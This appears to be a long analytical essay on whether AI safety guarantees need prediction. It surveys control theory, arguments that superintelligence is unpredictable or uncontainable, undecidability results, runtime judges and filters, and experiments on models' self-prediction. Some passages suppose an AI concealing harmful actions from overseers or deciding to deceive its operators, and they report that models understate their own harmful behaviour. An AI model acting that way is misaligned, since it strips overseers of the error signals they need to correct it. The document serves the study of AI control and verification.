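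The *data-rate theorem* sets a limit on how crude the information can be. At each step, the range in which the state might lie grows by a factor of *a*, and a message with *M* possible values can divide that range into *M* pieces. The controller therefore needs more than log₂ *a* bits per step. A system with several growing components needs the sum of their rates. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg credit this result to Nair and Evans in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*. Kostina and colleagues show that when the number of possible messages is fixed, the smallest whole number greater than *a* is enough, so *a* = 1.5 requires two messages and *a* = 2.5 requires three. Engineers can calculate a similar rate of expansion for nonlinear systems, but *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) notes that this rate is not automatically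 the minimum data rate.

A controller needs a higher data rate when it doesn't know the plant exactly. Okano and Ishii (2014), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, derive the minimum rate for a broad class of controllers when *a* is uncertain. If *a* is known only to lie within 0.4 of 2.5, their formula requires at least four messages per step. A controller that knew *a* to be 2.9, the worst value in that range, would need only three. In their setting too, control fails once the uncertainty reaches 1.

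All of this information is about what has already happened. The theorem sets a minimum on observation, but a designer who meets it doesn't need to know the next disturbance in advance.

### Controlling a system that nobody can forecast

Chaotic systems are the standard example of unpredictability. They follow exact rules, but tiny differences in the starting point grow until they dominate. The *logistic map* is the simplest case:

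*x*(*t*+1) = *r* *x*(*t*)(1 − *x*(*t*)).

At *r* = 3.9 the state varies irregularly between about 0.095 and 0.975. Two starting points that differ by one part in ten billion typically lead to unrelated states after about fifty steps, so nobody can forecast the long-run path from measurements of realistic precision.

The map nevertheless has a point, *x** = 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.744, where the state would stay if placed there exactly. The point is unstable, because a small deviation *e* from it becomes roughly −1.9*e* at the next step. But a small change in *r* also moves the next state, by about 0.19 times the change. A controller can therefore wait until the state comes within 0.01 of 0.744 and then raise *r* by 9.97*e*, which cancels the deviation almost completely. The remaining deviation is about −8.8*e*², so a deviation of 0.01 shrinks to less than 0.001 after one step and to less than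 0.00001 after two. The controller never changes *r* by more than 0.1, and the changes it needs to make soon become very small.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke introduced this method in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) and tested it on the Hénon map, a two-dimensional relative of the logistic map. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, and an operator can choose the most useful one and hold the system to it. A record of past measurements is enough to estimate where the orbit lies, how fast deviations from it grow, and how it shifts when the parameter changes, so the operator does not need the system's equations. Experimenters soon used the method to control a physical system and switch it between two orbits at will.

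The method has two drawbacks. The first is that the system behaves chaotically until it happens to come close to the chosen orbit, and the wait gets longer as the permitted adjustments get smaller. In the logistic example, halving the largest permitted change in *r* roughly doubles the average wait. The second is that noise can push the state away from the orbit. If the noise is bounded and small enough (below about 0.009 in the example), the state stays close to the orbit. Ott and colleagues found that occasional larger shocks sometimes drive the state away, and it then wanders chaotically until it returns.

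So some unpredictable systems can be controlled. The controller only has to predict the next step near one chosen state, which is possible even though no one can predict the fiftieth. But the example does not show that the system is safe while the controller waits for the state to come near 0.744. If a state of 0.95 would cause an explosion, this method would not prevent it, because the state may well pass through 0.95 first.

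### When the law of the plant is unknown

In every example so far, the designer knew the general form of the plant, at least near the target. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, asked what feedback can do without this knowledge. Their plant is

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*)) + *u*(*t*) + *d*(*t*),

where *d* is bounded but nobody knows the bound, and *f* could be any function whose steepness over long distances is at most *L*. More exactly, |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L*|*x* − *y*| + *c* for some constant *c*, with *L* as small as possible. They allowed every feedback law that uses only past and present observations, however complicated. If *L* is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91, a single law keeps the state bounded for every such *f*. At or above that value, every law fails for some *f*.

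The successful law is simple. It looks for the past state closest to the present one, assumes that *f* will do now roughly what it did then, and aims for the middle of the range visited so far. The odd-looking threshold comes from the way this can go wrong. Suppose the state lands outside the old range by a gap *g*. The closest experience is then a distance *g* away, so the estimate of *f* may be wrong by *Lg*, ignoring constants. The next state may therefore miss the middle of the range by *Lg*. Since the edge is half the range's width from the middle, the new gap is *Lg* minus half the width, and the width is the sum of all the gaps so far. This gives

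*g*(*n*+1) = (*L* + ½) *g*(*n*) − *L* *g*(*n*−1).

If the equation *z*² − (*L* + ½)*z* + *L* = 0 has real solutions, the gaps can grow forever, with each surprise moving the state further outside the range where the controller has experience. If it has no real solutions, the gaps oscillate and eventually one turns negative, which means the state has landed inside the known range, where the controller has experience of nearby states. Real solutions exist when (*L* + ½)² ≥ 4*L*, which for steep functions means *L* ≥ 3/2 + √2.

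Guo also describes a limit on how infrequently a controller can measure the state. For an unknown plant in continuous time with slope at most *L*, no control law works if *L* times the interval between measurements exceeds 7.53, but some control law works if the product is below log 4, or about 1.39. His survey leaves the range in between open.

The systems people worry about are far more complex than one with a single state, and feedback can guarantee less as dimensions are added. Liu's (2026) preprint, *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, extends the threshold to states made of *d* numbers that all affect one another. The threshold stays above 1 but falls towards it as *d* grows. It is below 1.141 for 100 numbers and below 1.01975 for 1,000. A plant with a slope below 1 stays bounded without any control. With a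 thousand coupled quantities and nothing known except the slope, feedback can therefore guarantee boundedness for hardly any plants that would not have stayed bounded anyway, even though the controller in Liu's setting measures and acts on every quantity.

This result supports pessimism about control better than the good regulator theorem does. Someone who connects an unfamiliar, strongly coupled system to a feedback loop, planning to learn how it works along the way, can't count on the loop to keep it in bounds. But the result is about the worst *f* among all functions of a given slope, and knowing the structure of *f* can make control possible above the threshold. In the linear example, *a* could be 10, far above the threshold, and *u* = −10*x* would still hold the state within 0.1. Xie and Guo show that even modest knowledge helps. The threshold for a single state rises if the controller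 knows that *f* has a certain symmetry, so that observing it at *x* also reveals its value at −*x*. The threshold measures how much a designer loses by knowing nothing about structure, and an AI developer who can choose the structure need not lack that knowledge.

### A feedback rule that assumes nothing about the data

Adaptive conformal inference is a feedback method whose guarantee holds for any sequence of data. It builds on *conformal prediction*, which turns the output of any forecasting model into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. Conformal prediction normally assumes that past and future data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped this assumption by adding a feedback loop.

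Let *α* be the target rate of error, say 0.1, so that the right answer should fall outside the set in one round out of ten. The method keeps a working value *α*ₜ, and a lower working value produces a wider set. After each round it sets

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a step size *γ* of 0.01, a miss lowers the working value by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when there are nine successes for every miss.

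The proof takes only a few lines. If the working value falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss. The working value therefore always stays between −*γ* and 1 + *γ*. But it is also the starting value plus *γ* times the running total of all the differences between the target and the errors, so this total can't grow without limit either. After *T* rounds, the average error differs from the target by at most

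(max{*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁} + *γ*) / (*Tγ*).

With a starting value of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, this is (0.9 + 0.01)/100 = 0.0091. The method will miss between 909 and 1,091 times, even if an opponent who knows how it works chooses the data. The mechanism resembles an integral controller, which also acts on a running total of past errors.

Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a target error rate of 10%. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, the ordinary method missed this target badly during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed about as close to 90% coverage as random variation allows, without anyone having to predict the crisis.

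The guarantee is still weak, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also notes, because it covers only the average over the whole stream of data. Errors can therefore cluster. If the working value starts at 0.1, twelve misses in a row are enough to make the set include everything. But after a long run of successes, the working value may be close to 1 and the sets very narrow. An opponent who waited for that moment could cause more than a hundred misses in a row without breaking the guarantee. The method can also meet its target with useless sets that contain everything in nine rounds and nothing in the tenth.

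If a single miss is fatal, a guarantee of about 1,000 misses in 10,000 rounds is worthless. Even lowering the target to zero doesn't solve the problem, because the rule then changes the working value only after a miss, which is already fatal.

### Errors that come too late or cannot be undone

Feedback corrects an error only if someone or something detects it in time and an available action can reverse it. The linear example met both conditions because the measurements arrived promptly and the controller could push as hard as necessary.

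Suppose instead that *a* is 1.5 and the controller can never push harder than 0.3. While the state is within 0.4 of zero, the controller can keep it there against any disturbance of up to 0.1. Once the state passes 0.8, no push can bring it back, even with the help of a disturbance of that size and even if the controller measures everything perfectly and without delay. At 0.9, a full push and the most helpful disturbance give 1.35 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.95, and the next step takes the state further still. A single disturbance of 0.9 can take the state from zero to past 0.8. Kostina and colleagues have a scheme that recovers from rare large shocks, but it doesn't limit how hard the controller can push.

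Detection can also fail. The guarantee of adaptive conformal inference depends on receiving the correct answer after every round. A bank can often reverse a mistaken transfer if it spots the mistake the same day, but a mistake that nobody notices produces no error signal, and an AI system that conceals a harmful action deprives its overseers of that signal. Some harms are permanent even when they are visible at once, such as the publication of instructions for a weapon, which nobody can recall once they have been copied.

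Keeping a system safe from errors of this kind does require property prediction. Engineers must know before the first step that the state will never pass 0.8, because they can't learn from a first failure without letting the disaster happen. Similarly, the designer of a runtime monitor that blocks actions before they take effect must know beforehand which actions to block. But guaranteeing that the state stays within the limit doesn't require forecasting its path. In the example, the guarantee depends on the value of *a*, the largest possible disturbance, and the strength of the controller's push. If any of these is wrong, the guarantee fails, so an engineer who wants more protection can leave a margin for error in each.

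## Predicting what a smarter system will do, and predicting whether it stays safe

To choose a safety margin, engineers must know roughly what the system they want to control can do. That knowledge may seem out of reach if the system is an AI smarter than they are. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof that no person can predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which it defines as a system smarter than any person.

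### The proof and its steps

No one can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person.

The idea predates the proof. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves.

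A reader of the Arbital entry asked whether a person could predict Deep Blue by working through its program on paper. If a program takes a billion steps to choose a move, a clerk doing one step per second with a pencil would work out that move in about 32 years. If speed is part of intelligence, the clerk can work out every decision without being as smart as the program, so the step from "makes the same decisions" to "is as smart" fails. If speed is not part of intelligence, the clerk is as smart as the program. But a patient enough clerk can follow any program, so no program would be smarter than every person, and the proof would not apply to anything that runs on a computer.

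The proof therefore doesn't rule out a predictor with more time. Arbital more carefully claims only that people can't predict the moves "without machine aid". In practice, more time or computing power helps little. A prediction that arrives 32 years after the move is useless to an overseer. A fast computer could run a copy of the system, but that means running the system whose safety is in doubt, on inputs that people may not know yet. Overseers plausibly still can't foresee each action of a much more capable system in time, but that is a practical claim about resources.

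The proof also assumes that the person predicts every decision. Rejecting that assumption means only that the person fails to predict at least one decision, and they might still predict nearly all the others. In the subtitle of the published version of *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy claims only that accurately predicting "all" actions of a smarter agent is impossible. Arbital makes an exception for domains so simple that people already know perfect play, such as tic-tac-toe, where no opponent, however intelligent, can beat a person who plays correctly.

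The proof covers only full prediction, and the same reasoning fails when applied to a property of the system's behaviour. Suppose a person can predict that a superintelligence will never send command B. That person can also refrain from sending command B, which takes no intelligence, so there is no contradiction.

Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He writes that people can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps, much as they predict physical processes without following atoms. He still concludes that unpredictability makes 100% safe AI impossible. He argues that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe, so knowing where a system will end up isn't enough. This is a better argument than his proof, because a system could cure a disease by a route that kills people. But harming nobody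 along the way is itself a property of the path, and his proof gives no reason to think that someone must be able to list the steps to know that it holds.

### Predicting the win without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, explained how someone can know an outcome without knowing the actions that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for either of them. He can still test his belief that Kasparov is better, because it implies that Kasparov will win.

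In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict a single turn. He has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there, but he doesn't even have to know where the drive starts.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* distinguishes this kind of unpredictability from randomness. In its example, a human opponent writes down a probability for every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The opponent's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the opponent expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unexpected move from Deep Blue is probably better than anything the opponent had seen, while one from RandomBlue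 is probably a blunder. Because the opponent knows how each program chooses its moves, the opponent knows something about the likely result that the move-by-move forecasts leave out. Arbital adds that this can happen only because the opponent lacks the computing power to work out whole games from those forecasts.

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* compared this to a thermostat, whose owner can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will switch on.

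This kind of prediction extends only to outcomes that the goal specifies. Yudkowsky can expect to reach the airport, but he can't tell from his friend's goal of getting there whether his friend will jump a red light on the way. The prediction also requires knowing the goal. Everyone knows the goal in chess, so the weaker player can predict that they will lose.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the AI safety version of this argument intriguing but fallacious. It usually uses the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Proponents say that nobody needs to predict AlphaGo's next move, because it is enough to know that the move will bring it closer to winning. They conclude that nobody needs to predict what an advanced AI system will do either, provided that its goals match human ones.

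### Whether knowing the goal already requires prediction

Their reply is about how anyone could come to know the goal. A *utility function* describes a system's goals by giving each outcome a value, which is higher for outcomes the system favours. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish three views of what such a function is, and argue that it doesn't let people avoid prediction under any of them.

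If a utility function is a summary of a system's dispositions, then saying that rabbits desire carrots means that they tend to eat them, and saying that an AI system wants to hurt people means that it tends to hurt them. Predicting the behaviour from the goal would then be circular, because a claim about the goal is already a claim about the behaviour.

If the system instead learns its utility function in training, nobody can be sure which function it learned. Their robot that came to prefer red floors illustrates this. In *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn adds that people can find out what a chess program has learned by running it, but that this isn't feasible for a system that may be dangerous. Any other way of finding out would itself be a method of prediction.

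Engineers could instead build the function in. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this would solve the prediction problem, but they call such functions a technological fantasy.

The reply succeeds against the view that aligned goals make prediction unnecessary. Its point about learned goals is strong, but its charge of circularity is weaker. When people infer dispositions from past behaviour and use them to predict later behaviour, they are using ordinary induction, which isn't circular, though it can fail when circumstances change.

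The distinction between actions and outcomes holds in all three cases. A person who knows that rabbits eat carrots doesn't know which carrot a rabbit will eat first. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the criterion it used to choose moves but couldn't foresee the moves. So when Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a hard-wired goal would solve the prediction problem, they can only mean property prediction. Under their reply, developers still have to show that a property holds, but they don't need full prediction to do so.

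People can also make some property predictions without knowing a system's goals. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board still knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The novice knows this because the program has no arm, and would know it whatever the program's utility function was. None of the three views is relevant to this kind of prediction, which gets harder to make as people connect a system to more things.

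### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a second argument, which is meant to show that even a method designed for one highly intelligent system can't establish that the system is safe. It starts from *deliberation*, the weighing of reasons for and against an action or a belief, and has two premises:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
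2. If a safety-prediction algorithm exists for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system can use it to predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that changes how likely it is to act unsafely.

If both are true, no such algorithm exists. Predicting a result here means knowing it before deliberating. The premise about deliberation rests on the intuition that someone who hasn't yet weighed the reasons may always have missed one that would change the result. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they have no argument for it from first principles.

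They first consider the objection that deliberation is a physical process and so must be predictable from its mechanism. They agree that an outsider who knew enough about someone's brain might predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. But the calculation would take far more computing than the choice itself, so the diner couldn't use it to cut the deliberation short. They also consider the objection that the limit may apply only to human minds. They answer that the limit comes from the structure of weighing reasons, which isn't specifically human, though they allow that the whole apparatus of reasons might be.

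The premise about the algorithm depends on three further claims: the algorithm's verdict must cover the deliberation that matters for safety, a sufficiently intelligent system must be able to use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself, and a safety algorithm must be simpler than the system it evaluates. Designers might deny the system its own source code, or otherwise stop it from running the algorithm. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find this ad hoc, because nobody knows how to build a flexible learner that can't learn one particular simple thing. They don't rule out a safety algorithm more complex than the system, but then someone has to make sure that the algorithm isn't itself a general intelligence that needs checking.

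That last objection is stronger than they allow. A program can be simple, in the sense of being short, and still take a very long time to run. A program that tries every possible case is an example, and it clearly isn't a general intelligence. An AI system that ran such a checker on itself would finish deliberating long before the checker finished, so the checker wouldn't cut its deliberation short. The conflict with the nature of deliberation arises only if the checker is faster than the system, and a developer who checks a system before release doesn't need a checker that fast.

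The argument also moves from a claim about knowing the result of a deliberation in advance to a claim about knowing a property of that result. A chess player who is still thinking doesn't know which move she will make, but she can be certain that it will be legal, because she considers only legal moves. That certainty doesn't make her deliberation pointless. The argument is stronger when the system is deliberating about the safety property itself, for example when it is deciding whether to deceive its operators and nothing outside its reasoning would stop it.

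A probabilistic version of the argument would need the premise that no intelligent system can predict its own decisions even with high probability. They reject that premise because people make such predictions all the time. For example, someone can be fairly confident, without much reflection, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. So the argument, if it works, rules out proofs of safety but not statistical prediction. In *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn describes the argument as based on intuition and inessential to the essay's main point.

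### Experiments on self-prediction

Researchers have tested how well language models predict their own behaviour. These experiments show how accurate self-prediction is in practice and whether a model can predict itself better than an outsider can, but they can't settle whether certainty is possible.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts without writing the answers first. A model might have to say whether its continuation of a number sequence would be even or odd, or what the second character of its answer would be. Before fine-tuning, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on records of its own behaviour, fine-tuned a second model on the same records, and compared how well the two predicted the first model's behaviour on new tasks.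 Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

Models' advantage in predicting themselves disappeared in the cases closest to safety. When predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the length of a reply, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating its answer, which would work only for short answers. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's past behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time.

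Later results are mixed, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on insecure code could say that their code was insecure, although nobody had trained them to describe it. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), training greatly improved two small models' predictions of their own behaviour, but a different model trained on the same data did just as well.

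Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models questions that matter more for safety, such as whether they would misuse a tool or lie under pressure. Across nine evaluations, the rates that models predicted for themselves had almost no correlation with the measured rates (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but it was 0.28 when they answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general", so they seem to have had no special knowledge of themselves. Questions in the first person also made them understate harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on its own record taught it some narrow self-predictions, but it also changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

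An overseer therefore shouldn't rely on asking a model what it will do. But an outside observer can partly predict the outcome of a model's reasoning before the reasoning ends. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a simple classifier used a model's internal activations after the first step of its written reasoning. Given one attempt that would succeed and one that would fail, it ranked them correctly about 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports 76% after 48 tokens (words or parts of words), in cases where the model had not yet stated an answer. That sample had only 45 wrong answers, and across questions the classifier did not beat a fine-tuned language model given only the visible text. Both experiments predicted whether answers would be correct, not whether actions would be safe, and their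 error rates are far too high for a safety guarantee.

### Processes without a shortcut

The intuition that deliberation has no shortcut resembles an idea from the study of computation. Some processes do have shortcuts. If a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over every minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes because 100 is even. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, called a process *computationally irreducible* if it has no such shortcut. Finding its exact state after a million steps requires running all million steps or doing a comparable amount of work. Yampolskiy cites this idea in support of unpredictability.

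Wolfram's main examples are *cellular automata*. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours' colours. A rule sets the new colour for each of the eight patterns three cells can have, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some produce rows that look random, and Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most of the complicated rules are irreducible.

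Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether such automata become predictable in less detail. They used *coarse-graining*, which means grouping neighbouring cells into blocks, giving each block a label, and looking for a rule that predicts the labels without using the individual cells.

Rule 146 is one of the rules whose rows look random. A cell turns black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if one neighbour is black and the other two cells are white. Otherwise it turns white. We can divide the row into blocks of three cells and label a block 1 if all three are black and 0 otherwise. Three steps of rule 146 then change the labels exactly as one step of rule 128 would, and rule 128 is very simple. Under it, a block is labelled 1 only if it and both its neighbours were labelled 1, so stretches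 of 1s shrink from both ends.

This works because three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row, which can be confirmed by checking all 32 possible sets of five cells. Every run of three or more black cells therefore loses one cell at each end at every step. If the longest run in the starting row has 21 cells, we can know without calculating the colour of any cell that there will be no run of three from the tenth step onwards, however long the automaton continues.

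Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that nobody had proved rule 146 irreducible. Rule 110 is a firmer case because it is *universal*, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row. Yet no row after the starting row can contain the pattern white, black, white, black, white. Any five cells depend on only seven cells in the row before, so checking 2⁷ = 128 cases proves this for every starting row.

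Israeli and Goldenfeld call this coarse description trivial, but it matters for the argument about AI because it proves that Rule 110, a universal system (one able to run any program), will never produce a certain pattern. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that, strictly speaking, we can show safety only for systems that are not universal. Rule 110 is a counterexample if the specification forbids that pattern. It also fits their looser condition, that harmful behaviour must not depend on arbitrary computations.

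Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether the other 16 have none or whether finding one only needed more computing power. The 240 figure overstates how many rules are predictable, since a coarse description can be as complicated as the original rule. For rule 110, grouping cells into blocks of six only reduced the 64 possible blocks to 63 labels.

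### When safety depends on the details

Coarse-graining works under an exact condition. Let *f* be one step of the system and let *P*(*x*) be the coarse label of the detailed state *x*. The labels can be predicted from labels alone if, for all states *x* and *y*,

*P*(*x*) = *P*(*y*) implies *P*(*f*(*x*)) = *P*(*f*(*y*)).

In other words, differences that the labels ignore now must not affect the labels later. If the labels are "safe" and "unsafe", a safety guarantee requires only that every safe state lead to another safe state, which makes safety an invariant. The guarantee doesn't restrict what happens after an unsafe state.

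A payment limit is a property of this kind. A program may choose an amount by an irreducible calculation, but if its last step blocks any payment above the limit, the details of the calculation don't matter. Whether a financial adviser's recommendations will ever ruin a client, however, depends on the advice, the client and the market. Two recommendations that look equally sound today can have very different results, and nobody has a short list of labels that reliably separates them.

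The answer to a yes-or-no question about a system can also depend on the system's details. Israeli and Goldenfeld note in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that it is undecidable whether a universal automaton will ever settle into a resting state, because this is a form of the halting problem. The answer can depend on every cell in the starting row.

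Designers have some influence over whether a property is predictable. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton in which each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The letters are irreducible, but the digits stay predictable because the letters never affect them. A designer who wants a guarantee about one part of a system can similarly try to isolate it from the rest.

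Some coarse descriptions in physics are less secure. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office, whose individual paths become unpredictable after a few collisions. People can still predict the room's temperature, because the arrangements of molecules that would make the prediction wrong almost never arise by chance. But an intelligent system doesn't choose its actions by chance, and it may search for the rare case in which an average fails. The proofs about rules 146 and 110 hold for every starting row, so even a deliberate search would find no exception.

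## What undecidability proofs show about verifying programs

Rule 110 can perform any computation, yet checking 128 cases proves that one pattern never appears in it. Other programs and properties may have no such short check. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that for some questions about programs, no single method works in every case. These undecidability results concern predicting a program's properties, so they are a more direct obstacle to safety guarantees than Yampolskiy's proof about the decisions of a superintelligence.

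### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from 100 to zero stops, while one that searches until it finds a number that is both even and odd never does. The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in every case.

Suppose an algorithm, *D*, could always determine whether a program halts on a given input. We could then write a program, *G*, that takes the text of any program *n* and runs *D* to find out whether *n* halts when given its own text. *G* loops forever if *D* returns "halts" and stops if *D* returns "never halts". When *G* is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what *D* returns, so *D* is wrong about *G* and cannot exist.

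Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never halts. If there were one, we could run it alongside the program, and one of the two would always finish, which would solve the halting problem. Most impossibility proofs about AI safety rest on this asymmetry. We can still prove that a particular program runs forever, such as one that halts only when it finds an odd number divisible by two.

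In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property that depends only on a program's outputs for each input, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. *Rice's theorem* states that no algorithm can decide such a property for all programs. Doubling every number received is one such property. Given any program *M* and input *w*, we can write a new program that runs *M* on *w*, discards the result, and then doubles the number it was given. The new program doubles every number if *M* halts on *w*, and otherwise never produces an output. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program doubles numbers could therefore be used to decide whether any program halts. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

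### A program that does harm only if another one halts

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to harm. Their proof has five steps:

1. Suppose that a program Harm(*R*, *D*) always determines correctly whether running program *R* on data *D* will harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*.
3. Write a program that simulates *T* on *I* internally, so that the simulation affects nothing outside, and then harms humans if the simulation finishes.
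4. This program harms humans if and only if *T* halts on *I*.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. In a 2016 preprint of their paper, they base this on the assumption that a superintelligence will include every program that a universal computer can run. They hold that strict containment requires simulating it.

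The proof does not depend on the program being intelligent. The program in step 3 can be a few lines long, and Harm is impossible because it would have to be right about every program. Yampolskiy, who also thinks that people cannot contain advanced AI, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. The proof also does not show that containment requires simulation. A checker could refuse the program in step 3 without simulating anything, because the program contains a harmful instruction. If *T* never halts, that refusal would be a mistake, but it would hurt nobody.

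In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), written for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, Jaime Sevilla and John Burden argue that the proof doesn't rule out practical work on the foundations of safety in future AI systems. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's calculator example shows why. Engineers build reliable calculators even though Rice's theorem covers "adds correctly" just as it covers doubling.

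The calculator comparison shows that "nobody can build a safe program" does not follow from "no method works for all programs". But a calculator is simple and everyone agrees on what it should do, so the comparison does not show that a highly capable AI system can have a checkable design.

### Building from parts already proved safe

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues assume that we have a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They accept that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether all its outputs would be acceptable. They propose that developers start with a finite set of components they have proved safe, and combine them only by operations they have proved preserve safety. Developers could build infinitely many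 systems this way, and all of them would be safe.

This kind of construction preserves halting. One layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always finishes, and so does a stack of layers. If the input has *L* bits, someone could in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and pass every output to the judge. In practice this is infeasible even for short inputs, because a text of 40 characters has about 320 bits, and 2³²⁰ is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

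Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, a filter replaces it with a default output that the judge accepts, so the final output always passes, whatever the network computed. In their simplest example, a network is supposed to output a probability but may produce any number. Changing numbers below 0 to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1 guarantees a valid probability.

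Other properties are more easily lost than halting when programs are combined. Two payment programs that each stay below a limit of 100 can spend 120 between them. Melo and colleagues raise a related problem with agents, in which a language model acts, reads the result and acts again. A judge that checks single outputs doesn't check what the whole loop does, and the loop may never stop. They propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, and suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps and about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would take two weeks to reach that limit. They acknowledge that halting makes a system's safety decidable but doesn't make the system safe, and that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

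### One machine or all finite machines

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that restricting AI to finite machines that halt only moves the problem elsewhere. The objection uses a theorem about *finite structures* that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with stated relations between them. One example is the complete record of a computation that halts, listing the contents of every memory cell at every step.

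Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic, a standard formal language, that are true in every finite structure. For any program *M*, we can write a statement that describes a complete record of *M* running until it halts. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when *M* halts, so if *M* never halts, the statement's negation is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed all such truths would therefore confirm that *M* runs forever whenever it does.

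This theorem rules out a general method for deciding safety across machines of every possible size, which a designer rarely needs. A developer about to switch on one machine with a known memory needs a certificate only for that machine, and Gumbau Mezquita states that exhaustive search can decide safety for any one fixed finite structure. But he argues that a system that modifies itself could turn into any finite configuration. His objection to Melo and colleagues therefore depends on his separate theorem about self-modification.

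Even a developer who wants a guarantee for machines of every size may be able to get one. No algorithm can list all the statements that are true at every finite size, but many of them are easy to prove individually. For example, every finite queue with at least one person in it has someone at the back.

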